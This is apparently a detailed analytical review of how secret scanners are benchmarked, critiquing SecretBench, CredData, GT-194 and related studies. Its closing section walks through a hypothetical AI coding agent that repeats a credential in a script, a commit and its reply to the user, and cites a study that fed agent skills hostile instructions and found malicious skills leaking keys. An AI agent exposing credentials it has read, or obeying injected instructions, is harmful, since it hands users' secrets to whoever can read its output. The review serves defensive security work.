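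Verification and known-value matching work well together. HashiCorp's *HCP Vault Radar for secret discovery enters limited availability* describes a scanner that does both and rates a leaked secret as more severe if Vault also holds it. But both checks would miss a customer's hexadecimal key printed without a name.

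## How scanners compare on public code

Many published scores for secret scanners come from two collections of labelled public code, SecretBench and CredData. Gitleaks found 88 percent of the distinct secrets in SecretBench but only 24 percent of those in CredData. Much of the gap probably comes from how each team collected its secrets, though the two tests may also have used different versions of Gitleaks.

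### How SecretBench chose its code

Basak and colleagues started from a public copy of 2.9 million GitHub repositories, dated September 2022. They searched it with 761 patterns, nearly all from TruffleHog, and found at least one match in 2.2 million repositories. After they removed forks, inactive projects and projects with few commits or only one contributor, 89,070 remained.

That was still far too many to inspect by hand, so a program picked a small set by repeatedly adding the repository that matched the most patterns not yet covered. It stopped when each common pattern had matches in at least ten chosen repositories and each rare pattern in at least two, which produced the final 818 repositories. More than half of the patterns, 390 of 761, had matched nothing, so SecretBench may have no examples of those credential types.

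This procedure gives rare credential types more weight than they have in ordinary code. The collection also dates from 2022, before OpenAI's `sk-proj-` keys and GitHub's new installation tokens existed, so SecretBench can't test whether a scanner finds them.

TruffleHog and Gitleaks collected candidate secrets from the full history of each repository. Two researchers independently labelled every candidate. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

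Reading code doesn't always reveal what a credential protects. *AssetHarvester* (Basak, English and colleagues, 2024) describes a customer database that was on a public internet address and had the password `123456`. In another example, `332315Yuan@`, which looks more like a real password, protected only a test database on the developer's own machine.

### How Samsung built CredData

Samsung's *CredData (Credential Dataset)* began with 19,486 popular repositories on 181 topics. The team removed those with unsuitable licences, checked the rest for words such as "password" and "secret", ran several open-source scanners, and reviewed the scanners' findings by hand. The April 2022 edition covers 297 repositories and has 73,842 labelled lines, of which 4,583 contain real credentials.

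The reviewers labelled each finding as true, false or a template (a placeholder). They labelled credentials in test directories as true, because they couldn't tell which ones worked and didn't want to exclude any that did. Before publication, Samsung replaced the real values with examples or random strings of the same kind. This protects the owners, but it prevents anyone from checking the labels with the credentials' issuers.

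Passwords make up 30 percent of the real credentials in CredData but only 1 percent of those in SecretBench. A scanner that is good at private keys and poor at passwords will therefore do much better on SecretBench.

Scores on CredData also depend on the edition. An earlier edition of *CredData (Credential Dataset)* listed 2,554 passwords, while the April 2022 edition has 1,395. Between the two editions, Gitleaks' recall rose from 18 to 24 percent, although it found only 56 more secrets. Nearly all of the increase came from changes to the labels, which reduced the number of secrets to find from about 6,000 to 4,583.

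### Nine scanners in 2023

In their comparative study, Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on SecretBench. Five were open source: Gitleaks, TruffleHog, Whispers, Repo-supervisor and Amazon Web Services' git-secrets. The other four were GitHub's scanner, GitGuardian's ggshield, SpectralOps and a product they call Commercial X because its vendor didn't want to be identified.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall, lenient | Recall, strict |
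|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% | 86% |
| SpectralOps | 1% | 67% | n/a |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 52% | 31% |
| Commercial X | 25% | 48% | 22% |
| ggshield | 19% | 46% | 23% |
| Whispers | 1% | 38% | 1% |
| GitHub | 75% | 36% | 3% |
| git-secrets | 5% | 21% | 4% |
| Repo-supervisor | 2% | 17% | n/a |

These figures are out of date. They cover Gitleaks 8.2.7 and TruffleHog 3.18.0, and GitHub has since added AI detection of passwords. At the time, no scanner had both high precision and high recall. SpectralOps raised about 1.55 million alerts, of which 4,777 matched a real secret, a precision of about 0.3 percent.

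The study's text gives GitHub's recall as 6 percent, but its table lists a strict recall of 3 percent and a lenient recall of 36 percent. The table's F1 score of 0.48 fits the lenient figure. *AssetHarvester* later quoted only the strict figure, which makes the scanner look almost useless, although it found more than a third of the distinct secrets.

Verification raised TruffleHog's precision from 6 to 90 percent, but TruffleHog then reported only 611 secrets. About 550 of those reports were correct, so even if none were duplicates, its recall was only 12 percent of the 4,457 secrets. Many of the misses may be harmless, since SecretBench also includes keys that no longer work.

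### What the two recall counts reward

The strict count checks each alert against a commit, file and line taken from the output of Gitleaks and TruffleHog. A scanner that reports a key once, at a different commit than the listed one, gets no credit even though its alert is correct. This may partly explain why GitHub's recall falls from 36 to 3 percent while Gitleaks loses only two points.

The lenient count ignores position, but it can be wrong in another way because it accepts strings that are only similar. The researchers allowed this because scanners print the same secret differently, for example with or without line breaks. They counted a match if either of two similarity measures was high enough. The threshold for one of them, Jaro-Winkler similarity, was 0.7.

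That threshold is too low for private keys. The basic Jaro score is the average of three numbers. The first two are the shares of characters in each string that can be paired with the same character in the other, up to about half the string's length away. The third falls from 1 towards 0.5 as more of the pairs are out of order. In two unrelated keys of 1,600 random Base64 characters, about 88 percent of the characters find a partner, and nearly all the pairs are out of order:

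(0.88 + 0.88 + 0.51) / 3 ≈ 0.76

By this estimate, a scanner that reported one private key could get credit for others in the same repository. That would explain how GitHub's scanner got credit for 1,606 distinct secrets with only 1,292 correct alerts. The researchers checked the matching program's labels for 100 reported secrets per scanner and found 97 percent correct. But this check could have missed the problem, because a real key matched to the wrong real key would still have the correct label.

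Private keys make up 63 percent of the distinct secrets, so errors in matching them could greatly affect the overall scores. With private keys excluded, lenient recall is 69 percent for Gitleaks, 49 for SpectralOps, 42 for GitHub, 41 for TruffleHog and 36 for ggshield.

### Recall by kind of credential

The table shows lenient recall for the six scanners with the most to compare, with the number of distinct secrets in brackets.

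| Kind | Gitleaks | SpectralOps | TruffleHog | Commercial X | ggshield | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private keys (2,800) | 99% | 77% | 59% | 57% | 53% | 33% |
| API keys (641) | 75% | 55% | 33% | 34% | 44% | 38% |
| Authentication tokens (537) | 56% | 43% | 58% | 27% | 33% | 48% |
| Generic secrets (132) | 94% | 61% | 14% | 42% | 58% | 42% |
| Database and server URLs (66) | 41% | 53% | 98% | 60% | 59% | 67% |
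| Passwords (60) | 85% | 55% | 17% | 57% | 15% | 23% |

TruffleHog found all but one of the database and server URLs, but only ten of the 60 passwords. Basak and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a scanner by the types of secret in a project. A team can't use that advice to choose a scanner for credentials it hasn't thought of.

Gitleaks seems to be the exception, scoring 94 percent on generic secrets and 85 percent on passwords, the two kinds of secret that fixed patterns should be worst at finding. Those scores reflect how SecretBench collected its secrets more than Gitleaks' ability to find passwords.

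### Scanners graded on their own finds

The study's overlap diagrams show that Gitleaks or TruffleHog found 4,455 of the 4,457 distinct secrets, which is expected because the candidates came from those two scanners. SpectralOps found 2,979 of the secrets and ggshield found 2,068, but each found only two that Gitleaks and TruffleHog had both missed.

Gitleaks' recall of 88 percent means that it found 88 percent of the secrets that it and TruffleHog found between them. Basak and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the results for both scanners but don't estimate by how much.

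The published counts allow a rough estimate. Gitleaks found 478 of the 641 API keys and TruffleHog found 211. Together that makes 689, which is 48 more than there are, so both scanners must have found about 48 of the same keys. Of the 211 API keys that TruffleHog found, Gitleaks found only those 48, or 23 percent. The same calculation works for the other kinds:

| Kind | Gitleaks' recall on SecretBench | Share of TruffleHog's finds that Gitleaks also found |
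|---|---|---|
| Private keys | 99% | 98% (1,607 of 1,648) |
| API keys | 75% | 23% (48 of 211) |
| Authentication tokens | 56% | 23% (70 of 308) |
| Generic secrets | 94% | 56% (10 of 18) |
| Database and server URLs | 41% | 40% (26 of 65) |
| Passwords | 85% | 10% (1 of 10) |

The counts in the last column are approximate because two secrets came from neither scanner and the study's totals for TruffleHog differ by 23 between the table and the diagrams. With only ten passwords, the last row is especially uncertain. Still, the 85 percent for passwords clearly reflects that about 50 of the 60 are in SecretBench only because Gitleaks found them.

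The last column doesn't show Gitleaks' true recall either, because TruffleHog mostly finds keys from issuers it has rules for, and the researchers chose the repositories to cover TruffleHog's patterns. A collection built around another scanner's rules would give different figures. But the figures in this column are closer to what an operator needs to know about unfamiliar credentials, because they show how Gitleaks does on secrets that somebody else collected.

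Private keys, with their fixed header, barely change. API keys and tokens, which need a rule for each issuer, change most.

Neither column includes credentials that both scanners missed, so for Gitleaks and TruffleHog, recall on SecretBench is best read as an upper estimate.

### Real secrets that count as false alarms

The same selection also affects precision. The researchers counted an alert as correct only if it matched a labelled secret in SecretBench, and as a false alarm otherwise. If ggshield reported a real password that Gitleaks and TruffleHog had both missed, the alert would lower ggshield's precision without raising its recall.

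It is unclear how often this happened. The researchers inspected 50 false alarms per scanner to find their causes, but they don't report how many were real secrets. SpectralOps had more than 1.54 million unmatched alerts. If one in a thousand was a real secret, the researchers counted about 1,500 correct alerts as false. Counting those alerts as correct would hardly change SpectralOps's precision, but they could be a large share of the unfamiliar credentials in the code.

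A scanner designed to find credentials that other scanners miss would therefore do badly in this comparison. SecretBench is a fairer test of whether a scanner can reject false alarms among the strings that Gitleaks and TruffleHog report. Rahman and colleagues used it this way to test their fine-tuned models.

### Why scanners missed secrets

Basak and colleagues also inspected 50 missed secrets per scanner and found three causes.

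The first was faulty expressions, such as Whispers' rule for variable names. Its developers could fix that rule without knowing about any new issuer.

Some scanners also skipped whole file types. For example, ggshield skipped HTML files, which hold 1,337 of the 15,084 real secrets in SecretBench. A scanner that skips those files can't have a strict recall above 91 percent, however good its rules are. Some of the HTML secrets were in tags and others in embedded JavaScript.

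The remaining cause was missing rules. TruffleHog had no rules for keys from IGDB, a video game database, or Mashape, a marketplace for APIs, and nobody had updated Whispers' rules since August 2021. The researchers could see the gaps in TruffleHog's rules only because Gitleaks had found secrets that TruffleHog missed. They don't report how many misses each cause explains, so the study can't show how much recall would improve if vendors added more rules.

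### Tuning a scanner to its benchmark

Samsung also develops a scanner, CredSweeper, which did far better on CredData than its competitors. It found 81 percent of the secrets with a precision of 92 percent. The scanner with the next highest recall, truffleHog3, found 55 percent with a precision of 15 percent, and detect-secrets found 38 percent with a precision of 14 percent.

CredSweeper had advantages over the other scanners. It uses a machine-learning model to judge candidates, and its score may partly reflect examples the model was trained on, because Samsung's comparison combined CredData's training and test data.

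The test data isn't fully independent either. CredSweeper reports a string only if its model's confidence score meets a threshold, which the user can choose. According to CredSweeper's *Overall Architecture*, its developers based the preset thresholds on F scores from the CredData test set, using several versions of the score, some weighted toward precision and others toward recall. This is a sensible way to set a threshold, but the same data can't show how well that threshold works elsewhere.

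CredSweeper has also influenced the labels. *Label "Template" migration (#231)*, a later revision of CredData, adds a labelling rule for credentials with a marker such as "example.com" nearby. These credentials count as false for rules that use machine learning but may count as true for other rules. The revised documentation says that the categories follow CredSweeper's rules. Another company's scanner might have good reason to report a credential near such a marker and still lose precision, because the label reflects how Samsung's scanner works.

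The revision also replaced the template label with one that covers placeholders, examples and test values, and changed the scoring program to count all of these as false. An operator who wants an alert for every possible password might prefer the older labels.

CredSweeper's lead in precision is so large that tuning may not explain all of it. But Samsung's table doesn't separate results for training and test data, so it's unclear how much of the 81 percent would remain on code from other projects.

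### Later versions

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the nine-scanner comparison with versions from 2025 or 2026. Mishra tested newer versions of Gitleaks and TruffleHog, but on generated credentials of ten known types, so the results can't be compared with recall on SecretBench.

In *Argus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four scanners on ten popular repositories, including Kubernetes and the machine-learning library Transformers. SpectralOps produced 637 false alarms, Gitleaks 635, TruffleHog 370 and Whispers 131. In the 2023 study, Gitleaks had raised far fewer false alarms than TruffleHog. The reversal may come from changes to the scanners, but it may also come from the choice of repositories, since two of the ten account for 77 percent of Gitleaks' false alarms.

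In a much larger scan of GitHub, GitLab and the Chinese code-hosting service Gitee, TruffleHog reported about 4.4 million strings. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 2,000 and judged fewer than 3.4 percent to be genuine leaks. TruffleHog's rules for GitHub and GitLab tokens produced 72.4 percent of all reports, many of them commit hashes. So a few loose rules can determine a scanner's overall precision, as private keys can its recall.

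Argus uses several language-model agents to decide whether a candidate is a real leak. They examine the string, then the text around it, and finally how the rest of the project uses it. In a test on 97 cases, Argus had a precision of 96.4 percent and a recall of 94.6 percent. But Wang and colleagues took those cases from a TruffleHog scan and limited them to ten common types, such as AWS, OpenAI and private keys. Only 57 of the cases were real secrets, and TruffleHog had already found all of them.

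## Recall on credentials missing from the rule libraries

Measuring what every scanner misses requires a set of credentials collected without scanners. The closest to this is GT-194, a benchmark from *Secrets That Survive Everything*. It contains 194 credentials from the JavaScript code of 113 web applications at one organisation. A language model and a human analyst identified them without using any scanner's rules.

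### What GT-194 contains

Hemanth Gorijala, the paper's author, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the code and a definition of a serious secret, but no access to the scanners' rules or findings. Claude flagged 247 candidates, including some repeats. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, also classified 207 of these as secrets. An analyst then reviewed the results and added credentials Claude had missed. Claude found 166 of the final 194, and 27 of the other 28 came only from the analyst.

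More than half of the credentials are for Microsoft's Azure cloud. The largest group is 54 keys for Azure API Management, a gateway that companies put in front of their APIs. Each key is 32 hexadecimal digits with no prefix, like the bare hexadecimal key in the earlier examples. Another 50 are client secrets, which applications use as passwords to log in to Azure. A further 37 are blocks of settings that developers encrypted with the CryptoJS library.

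Gorijala left out 249 Azure identifiers, such as application IDs, because they are public by design and grant no access on their own.

### Recall from 1 to 78 percent

| Scanner | Credentials found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 151 | 77.8% | 86.3% |
| TruffleHog | 71 | 36.6% | 89.9% |
| SecretFinder | 63 | 32.5% | 4.3% |
| JSluice | 62 | 32.0% | 41.1% |
| Titus | 40 | 20.6% | 78.4% |
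| JSMiner | 12 | 6.2% | 66.7% |
| Nuclei | 7 | 3.6% | 100% |
| Sensitive Discoverer | 7 | 3.6% | 46.7% |
| Cariddi | 2 | 1.0% | 100% |

Gorijala developed SecretSifter, the scanner with the highest recall. Some of the others have a different main purpose, such as Cariddi, which mainly crawls websites. The gaps between TruffleHog, SecretFinder and JSluice are too small to be reliable once Gorijala corrects for the number of comparisons.

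The next four scanners after SecretSifter all search static text, such as files or downloaded scripts. Their results by kind of credential were:

| Kind | Total | TruffleHog | SecretFinder | JSluice | Titus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API Management keys | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Azure client secrets | 50 | 41 | 35 | 33 | 22 |
| Encrypted settings | 37 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other API keys and tokens | 29 | 14 | 12 | 13 | 9 |
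| JWTs | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| Google API keys | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| CyberArk access details | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User passwords | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four scanners missed every credential of four kinds, which make up 98 of the 194 credentials. TruffleHog found 74 percent of the other 96, so its overall recall of 36.6 percent depends heavily on how many API Management keys and encrypted settings this organisation had. A company that used neither could get about twice the recall from the same scanner.

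According to Gorijala, the standard rule libraries of seven of the nine scanners had no rule for API Management keys. Sensitive Discoverer had no specific rule either, but a catch-all rule for values with "apikey" in the name found four of the 54 keys. That rule didn't match the names of the other 50.

### Adding six rules

TruffleHog, SecretFinder, JSluice and Titus let users add rules of their own. Gorijala wrote six for the most common shapes in the benchmark and gave the same six to all four scanners. The rules cover:

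- Azure application IDs
- Azure client secrets
- strings of 32 hexadecimal digits
- JWTs
- keys for Application Insights, Azure's monitoring service
- text encrypted with CryptoJS.

On a subset of 129 credentials, the added rules raised TruffleHog's recall from 7.0 percent (9 credentials) to 49.6 percent (64). The scanner was the same in both runs, so missing rules explain at least 55 of the 120 credentials it missed with its default settings. Across the four scanners, recall rose 3.9- to 7.1-fold. Without added rules, SecretSifter found 75.2 percent of the subset.

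This is the most informative comparison in the study because it shows why TruffleHog did badly. In the second run, the scanner could read the files, so it had lacked only a description of what to look for. The main table alone can't rule out other causes, such as an inability to handle JavaScript that build tools had compressed.

The size of the gain is less informative because the six rules fit this benchmark unusually well. Gorijala chose them after seeing which credentials were most common in it. An operator can tailor rules this way only for credentials it knows it uses. Even with these rules, TruffleHog missed half of the subset.

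Gorijala's follow-up paper, *SecretSifter*, repeats the comparison on a second benchmark of 198 values from 56 applications. On the 161 values in plain text, adding the six rules made the best static scanners statistically indistinguishable from SecretSifter. But 40 of the 161 are application IDs and resource addresses, which the first benchmark excluded because they aren't secrets. One of the six rules was written to match application IDs, so some of the improvement may come from matching those IDs.

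### Figures that conflict

The six rules should have found the API Management keys and the encrypted settings. One matches any standalone string of 32 hexadecimal digits, and another matches text that begins with `U2FsdGVkX1`, as the encrypted settings do. Gorijala states that the main results come from runs with the six rules in place, yet those results list no credentials of either kind as found by any of the four scanners. They also list none of the 153 application IDs as found, although one of the six rules is for them.

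The follow-up paper says that the eight rival scanners ran with default settings. That can't be true of JSluice's 62 finds in the first study, because Gorijala reports there that JSluice's own rules produced nothing on these files. The follow-up also gives exactly the same numbers of finds and false alarms for all eight scanners as the first study, even though the benchmarks differ. The second contains 33 Azure client secrets, fewer than the 41 that TruffleHog found in the first. Eight scanners are unlikely to produce identical totals on two different collections, so at least one of the tables probably doesn't describe the runs it is supposed to.

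The zeros in the breakdown are therefore reasonable evidence that the scanners' own libraries didn't cover these credentials, but weak evidence that an added rule would miss them.

The breakdown above leaves out SecretSifter because its results are inconsistent. Its finds by kind sum to 189, but its total is 151. Gorijala explains that some credentials have more than one label, but the sizes of the eight kinds sum to exactly 194, the number of credentials in the benchmark, so each credential is counted only once. SecretSifter missed five credentials according to the counts by kind, but 43 according to its total.

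The pairwise comparisons don't fit the breakdown either. In them, SecretSifter found all 71 credentials that TruffleHog found. If it also found all 54 API Management keys and all 37 encrypted settings, as Gorijala reports, it must have found at least 162, which is more than its total of 151. Only the total is usable for SecretSifter, and it is less certain than the decimal places suggest.

### Credentials that no scanner found

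The nine scanners tested in *Secrets That Survive Everything* together missed 43 of the 194 credentials, or 22 percent. SecretSifter found 151, and the paper's pairwise comparisons show that the other eight scanners found nothing it had missed. The paper reports that only 27 credentials, or 13.9 percent, escaped all nine scanners, but that count leaves out 16 that the scanners missed and Claude found.

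Gorijala says little about these 27 credentials except that they are neither API Management keys nor encrypted settings. A few more rules would find them if they share a format, but rules would be of little use if they are passwords made of ordinary words. Their labels are also the weakest in the benchmark, because GPT-5.5 checked only Claude's candidates and only the analyst judged these 27.

### How far the results apply elsewhere

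Most of the scanners had no rule for the API Management keys, but SecretSifter did. Gorijala points out that SecretSifter's rules were public before the benchmark existed and that none were derived from it, but acknowledges having developed several of them, including those for API Management keys and encrypted settings, already knowing that this organisation used such credentials. The 77.8 percent therefore shows what a scanner can do when its developer knows the environment, and is weak evidence of how SecretSifter would do on formats new to it.

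The results also depend on the organisation studied. At least 119 of the 194 credentials are for Azure services, and most of the applications share a build process, so their developers tend to store credentials in similar ways. Since a rule usually finds all the keys of a format or none, the 54 API Management keys add little more evidence than a handful would. The scanners might rank differently at a company that used Amazon's cloud.

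Claude's recall of 85.6 percent isn't an independent measurement, because Claude supplied most of the benchmark's answers. Any credential that both Claude and the analyst overlooked is missing from the benchmark, so every scanner's true recall may be lower than its score. Disputed labels could instead make measured recall too low. GPT-5.5 disagreed with 40 of Claude's 247 candidates, and if some of those stayed in the benchmark without being real secrets, a scanner that correctly ignored them lost recall.

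### Other measurements of recall

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in detecting Secrets in Android Apps*, Alecci, Samhi and colleagues (2025) also used a language model, in the detector SecretLoc, to search for credentials without scanner rules. They tested it on apps that another team had already searched with three older tools. Those tools had found 2,142 confirmed secrets, nearly all for Google services.

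SecretLoc first gives GPT-4o-mini an app's text resources and the strings from its code, and asks for possible secrets. The model then rechecks each one in its original context and either labels its type or rejects it. SecretLoc found 93 percent of the secrets that the older tools had found, plus 3,671 other strings.

The 93 percent figure measures recall only on secrets that older tools could find. The 3,671 figure counts the strings SecretLoc reported, some of which may be false alarms. Alecci and colleagues compared these strings with known formats and confirmed 1,576. If only those are real, the older tools together had found about 58 percent of the known total. Any further real secrets would lower that share.

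All but four of the confirmed extra credentials were Google credentials, whose formats the earlier team had already listed. The older tools must therefore have missed them for some reason other than an unfamiliar format, such as where they searched or what they filtered out. SecretLoc also found more than ten types that those tools had no way to detect, though some of these, such as GitHub tokens and RSA private keys, have well-known formats.

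Scanners can still help build a fairer benchmark if enough different ones are used. In *Hey, Your Secrets Leaked! Detecting and Characterizing Secret Leakage in the Wild*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues sampled projects from GitHub, the Python package index PyPI, and WeChat's mini-programs (small apps that run inside the messaging service) without first searching them for secrets. They then ran six scanners on the projects and labelled the results by hand, which produced 11,826 secrets.

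On this benchmark, Gitleaks had an F1 of 0.59 on GitHub, 0.26 on PyPI and 0.16 on WeChat. The scores were lower on PyPI and WeChat because Gitleaks raised more false alarms there. Its precision was 61 percent on GitHub but 27 percent overall. Solving the F1 formula for recall gives about 57 percent on GitHub and about 61 percent overall, so average recall on the other two platforms must be at least as high as on GitHub.

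Both recall figures are well below Gitleaks' 88 percent on SecretBench, whose candidate secrets came from Gitleaks and one other scanner. The versions and files differ too, but recall should fall when more scanners contribute secrets that Gitleaks can't find. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark still omits any secret that all six scanners missed.

### Issue reports

Issue reports mix code with ordinary prose, and developers often paste logs, commands and error messages into them. *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 software practitioners about how they find secrets there. Thirty-six said they looked by hand, 14 said they didn't notice until somebody pointed one out, and none used an automated tool.

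The researchers searched GitHub for issue reports containing words such as "key", "token" and "secret". They then used 761 regular expressions to pick candidates and labelled 5,881 of them as real secrets. The expressions have a recall of 100 percent on this collection, but only because every secret in it came from them. The more useful results show what happens when a detector filters the candidates:

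| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 6.8% | 100% |
| With an entropy check | 11.2% | 97.5% |
| With entropy, keywords and other heuristics | 13.0% | 68.7% |
| Regular expressions and a fine-tuned Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 94.1% |

Adding keywords and other heuristics lowered recall by another 29 percentage points and raised precision by less than two. These filters depend on conventions that programmers follow in code but people often ignore when describing a problem. Qwen-7B, a small open language model, did much better by reading the 200 characters around each candidate. It found 836 of the 888 secrets in the test set and raised 46 false alarms.

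The method's F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.82 when Ahmed and colleagues tested it on 178 real repositories. Neither result covers issue reports that contain none of the search words. As with any cascade, the results also exclude secrets that the rules don't select.

### Counting generic secrets

The largest collections of leaked credentials come from companies that continuously scan public code. These collections show what kinds of credentials a scanner finds, but not its recall, because nobody knows how many it missed.

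GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025. Detectors for specific services found 55.4 percent of them, and the other 44.6 percent, about 12.8 million, were generic. GitHub has also reported tens of millions of leaks, though McDaniel (2026) notes in *Public Secrets Monitoring* that totals differ by method.

The generic share fell from 53.7 percent a year earlier, even though the number of generic secrets rose from about 11.5 million. One reason is that GitGuardian added 105 specific detectors in 2025. Once GitGuardian writes a rule for a type of key, those keys no longer count as generic. The generic share therefore depends on the rule library as well as on what people leak.

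GitGuardian's "generic" group also includes private keys, which are easy to find because they have distinctive headers. The rest are passwords and custom tokens, which its scanner identifies by their randomness and context. The scanner probably misses more of these than of keys with a prefix, so the true share of generic secrets may be higher than the reported one. For example, if it found 90 percent of service-specific secrets and 60 percent of generic ones, the true generic share would be about 55 percent.

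### Services without a rule

GitGuardian found 113,000 DeepSeek keys in 2025 and cites them as an example of the delay before protection covers a new AI provider. It could count them because it had a rule for DeepSeek. Keys from a service without a rule would be in the generic group or missing from the count.

Provider counts give a rough idea of the gap. GitGuardian has observed more than 1,270 providers that issue keys in the code it scans. GitHub has 532 issuer-specific patterns, which would cover fewer than half of those providers even if each pattern covered a different one. The missing providers are probably smaller, so the share of leaked keys without a rule should be lower than the share of providers without one.

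As noted earlier, GitHub's push protection didn't recognise about half of the working credentials that Truffle Security found. That figure counts keys rather than providers, but it leaves out every format that Truffle Security's own scanner doesn't know.

### Container images, private servers and chat

GitGuardian also scanned GitLab servers and Docker registries that their owners had left open to the internet by mistake. A Docker registry stores container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, sometimes including its passwords.

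| Source | Specific | Generic | Generic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public GitHub commits, 2025 | 15.9 million | 12.8 million | 45% |
| Exposed GitLab servers | 20,000 | 37,000 | 65% |
| Exposed Docker registries | 9,000 | 14,000 | 61% |

A detector that works mainly from issuers' formats would have less to recognise in these private systems than on public GitHub. GitGuardian doesn't explain the difference. Companies may keep more passwords for their own databases and internal services in private systems. False alarms may also contribute, because GitGuardian describes its filter for false generic secrets only for the public GitHub data.

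Credentials in collaboration tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence are largely separate from those in code. Among GitGuardian's customers, 68 percent of the incidents detected in 2025 involved only code, 28 percent involved only collaboration tools, and 4 percent involved both. GitGuardian rated 56.7 percent of the incidents outside code as critical, compared with 43.7 percent of those in code. The company suggests that people often share credentials in these tools during urgent repairs. It doesn't report how many of the credentials found there were generic or how many its scanner missed.

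## Placing a detector between an AI agent and its outputs

In one task, an AI agent may add code to a repository, lines to a log and messages to a chat channel. A credential it reads at the start can end up in any of these places. An operator can check the agent's text with a detector, but agents write differently from programmers, and they often act before anyone can look at an alert.

### How credentials reach an agent's output

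Suppose someone asks an agent why a program has stopped sending mail.

1. The agent prints the program's settings file. The output includes the Orkney key, and the agent's software adds it to the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes.
2. The agent tests the key by putting it in a command.
3. The software logs the command.
4. The agent saves its test as a script and commits the script to the repository.
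5. It reports to the user that Orkney rejects the key, and quotes the key in full.

There are now five new copies of the key, although nobody asked the agent to reveal it. Credentials can also enter the context without any command. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* gives the example of a developer who pastes a failing request, including its key, into the chat. Radware's *The New .env* found live keys in the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of every session.

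Scripts that print too much are another common source of leaked credentials. An agent skill is a package of written instructions and scripts for a task such as using a Google account. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 on the marketplace SkillsMP. They searched the sample for words such as "token" and for known key prefixes, then filtered the results to 3,156 skills. They ran each of these with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an isolated container with fake credentials. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary request and three times on material containing a hostile instruction. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak.

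Confirmed leaks appeared in 520 skills, 3.1 percent of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. Of these skills, 83 were malicious. The other 437 had 1,371 issues caused by developers' mistakes, and 1,007 of those (73.5 percent) exposed credentials through printed output, mostly left over from debugging. Printing a credential on a developer's own screen does little harm, but an agent's software passes the model whatever a script prints. One skill for Google Workspace prints its access and refresh tokens, which the model can then repeat in a summary.

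It is less clear how many skills leak in ordinary use. The paper reports 466 out of 520, but by its own classification, 237 of the 437 flawed skills leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs. That leaves 283 skills, including the malicious ones, that leaked in two or more. The study also provides little evidence about unfamiliar formats, because Chen and colleagues dropped the 8,343 skills that contained none of their search terms and used fake credentials that resembled common ones, such as Amazon's and OpenAI's.

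### Credentials saved in approved commands

An agent's software can also store a credential in a file that people don't usually think of as output. Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands. If the user picks "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in a settings file inside the project. The rule can be a general pattern or the exact command, including any password in it.

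The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub for this file in November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), Apiiro found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 held at least one secret. They contained 1,379 different secrets, more than a third of which open a database directly. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports another 1,160 secrets from older versions of the file, shared settings and saved agent chats, for a total of 2,539.

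Apiiro counted a value only if it had a known key format, or if it was a password or token next to the address of a public server. The value also had to pass an AI review. The total therefore leaves out keys in unfamiliar formats that were not next to a public server's address. It may include keys that no longer work, since Apiiro tested none of them.

Secrets accumulate in the file as users approve more commands. Apiiro found a secret in one in ten files over 8 kilobytes, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes (reported in Cornelißen, 2026, *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*).

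Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file, but only on the computer where Claude Code created it. Of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, 539 had a commit that changed the file and named Claude as co-author. *SecBlog Weekly 011* (Reed, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, believes people created the exposed copies by hand and committed them. The security company Lakera also found the file outside GitHub, in 428 of about 46,500 published software packages, and 33 of those files held live credentials, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026).

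GitGuardian found that in 2025, AI-assisted commits leaked secrets at twice the rate of human developers' commits, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026). This doesn't show that the tools caused the difference, because people may use them more in new projects, where they also set up more keys.

### What changes from scanning code

Apiiro's files provide a rare measurement of how well scanners work on text that agents produce. Reed reports that Gitleaks flagged 564 of the 1,122 files, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. These counts imply that only 300 files were flagged by both scanners, so each missed about half of the files the other caught. They missed this many even though the secrets had a known format or a server address beside them.

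Reed's explanation is that a password in a command reads like ordinary text. Take these two commands:

```
PGPASSWORD=heron42lake psql -h db.example.com
sshpass -p heron42lake ssh reports@db.example.com
```

The name in the first example suggests that the value is a secret, but a catch-all rule that requires 3.5 bits of entropy would skip the value because it is too short. In the second example, the only clue is `-p`, which stands for "password" in this program and "port" in many others.

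Credentials in prose are even harder to detect. An agent might write, "I logged in as reports, and heron42lake still works." This sentence has neither an assignment sign nor the word "password" for a keyword rule to match. A learned detector might infer from "logged in" that heron42lake is a password, but Privacy Filter's recall of 36 percent on secrets without clues suggests that such sentences will often go undetected.

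The agent's software sometimes has context that is missing from the output. For example, when `cat mail_token.txt` prints a bare key, an operator can give the detector the command along with the output, so that the detector can use the word "token" in the filename.

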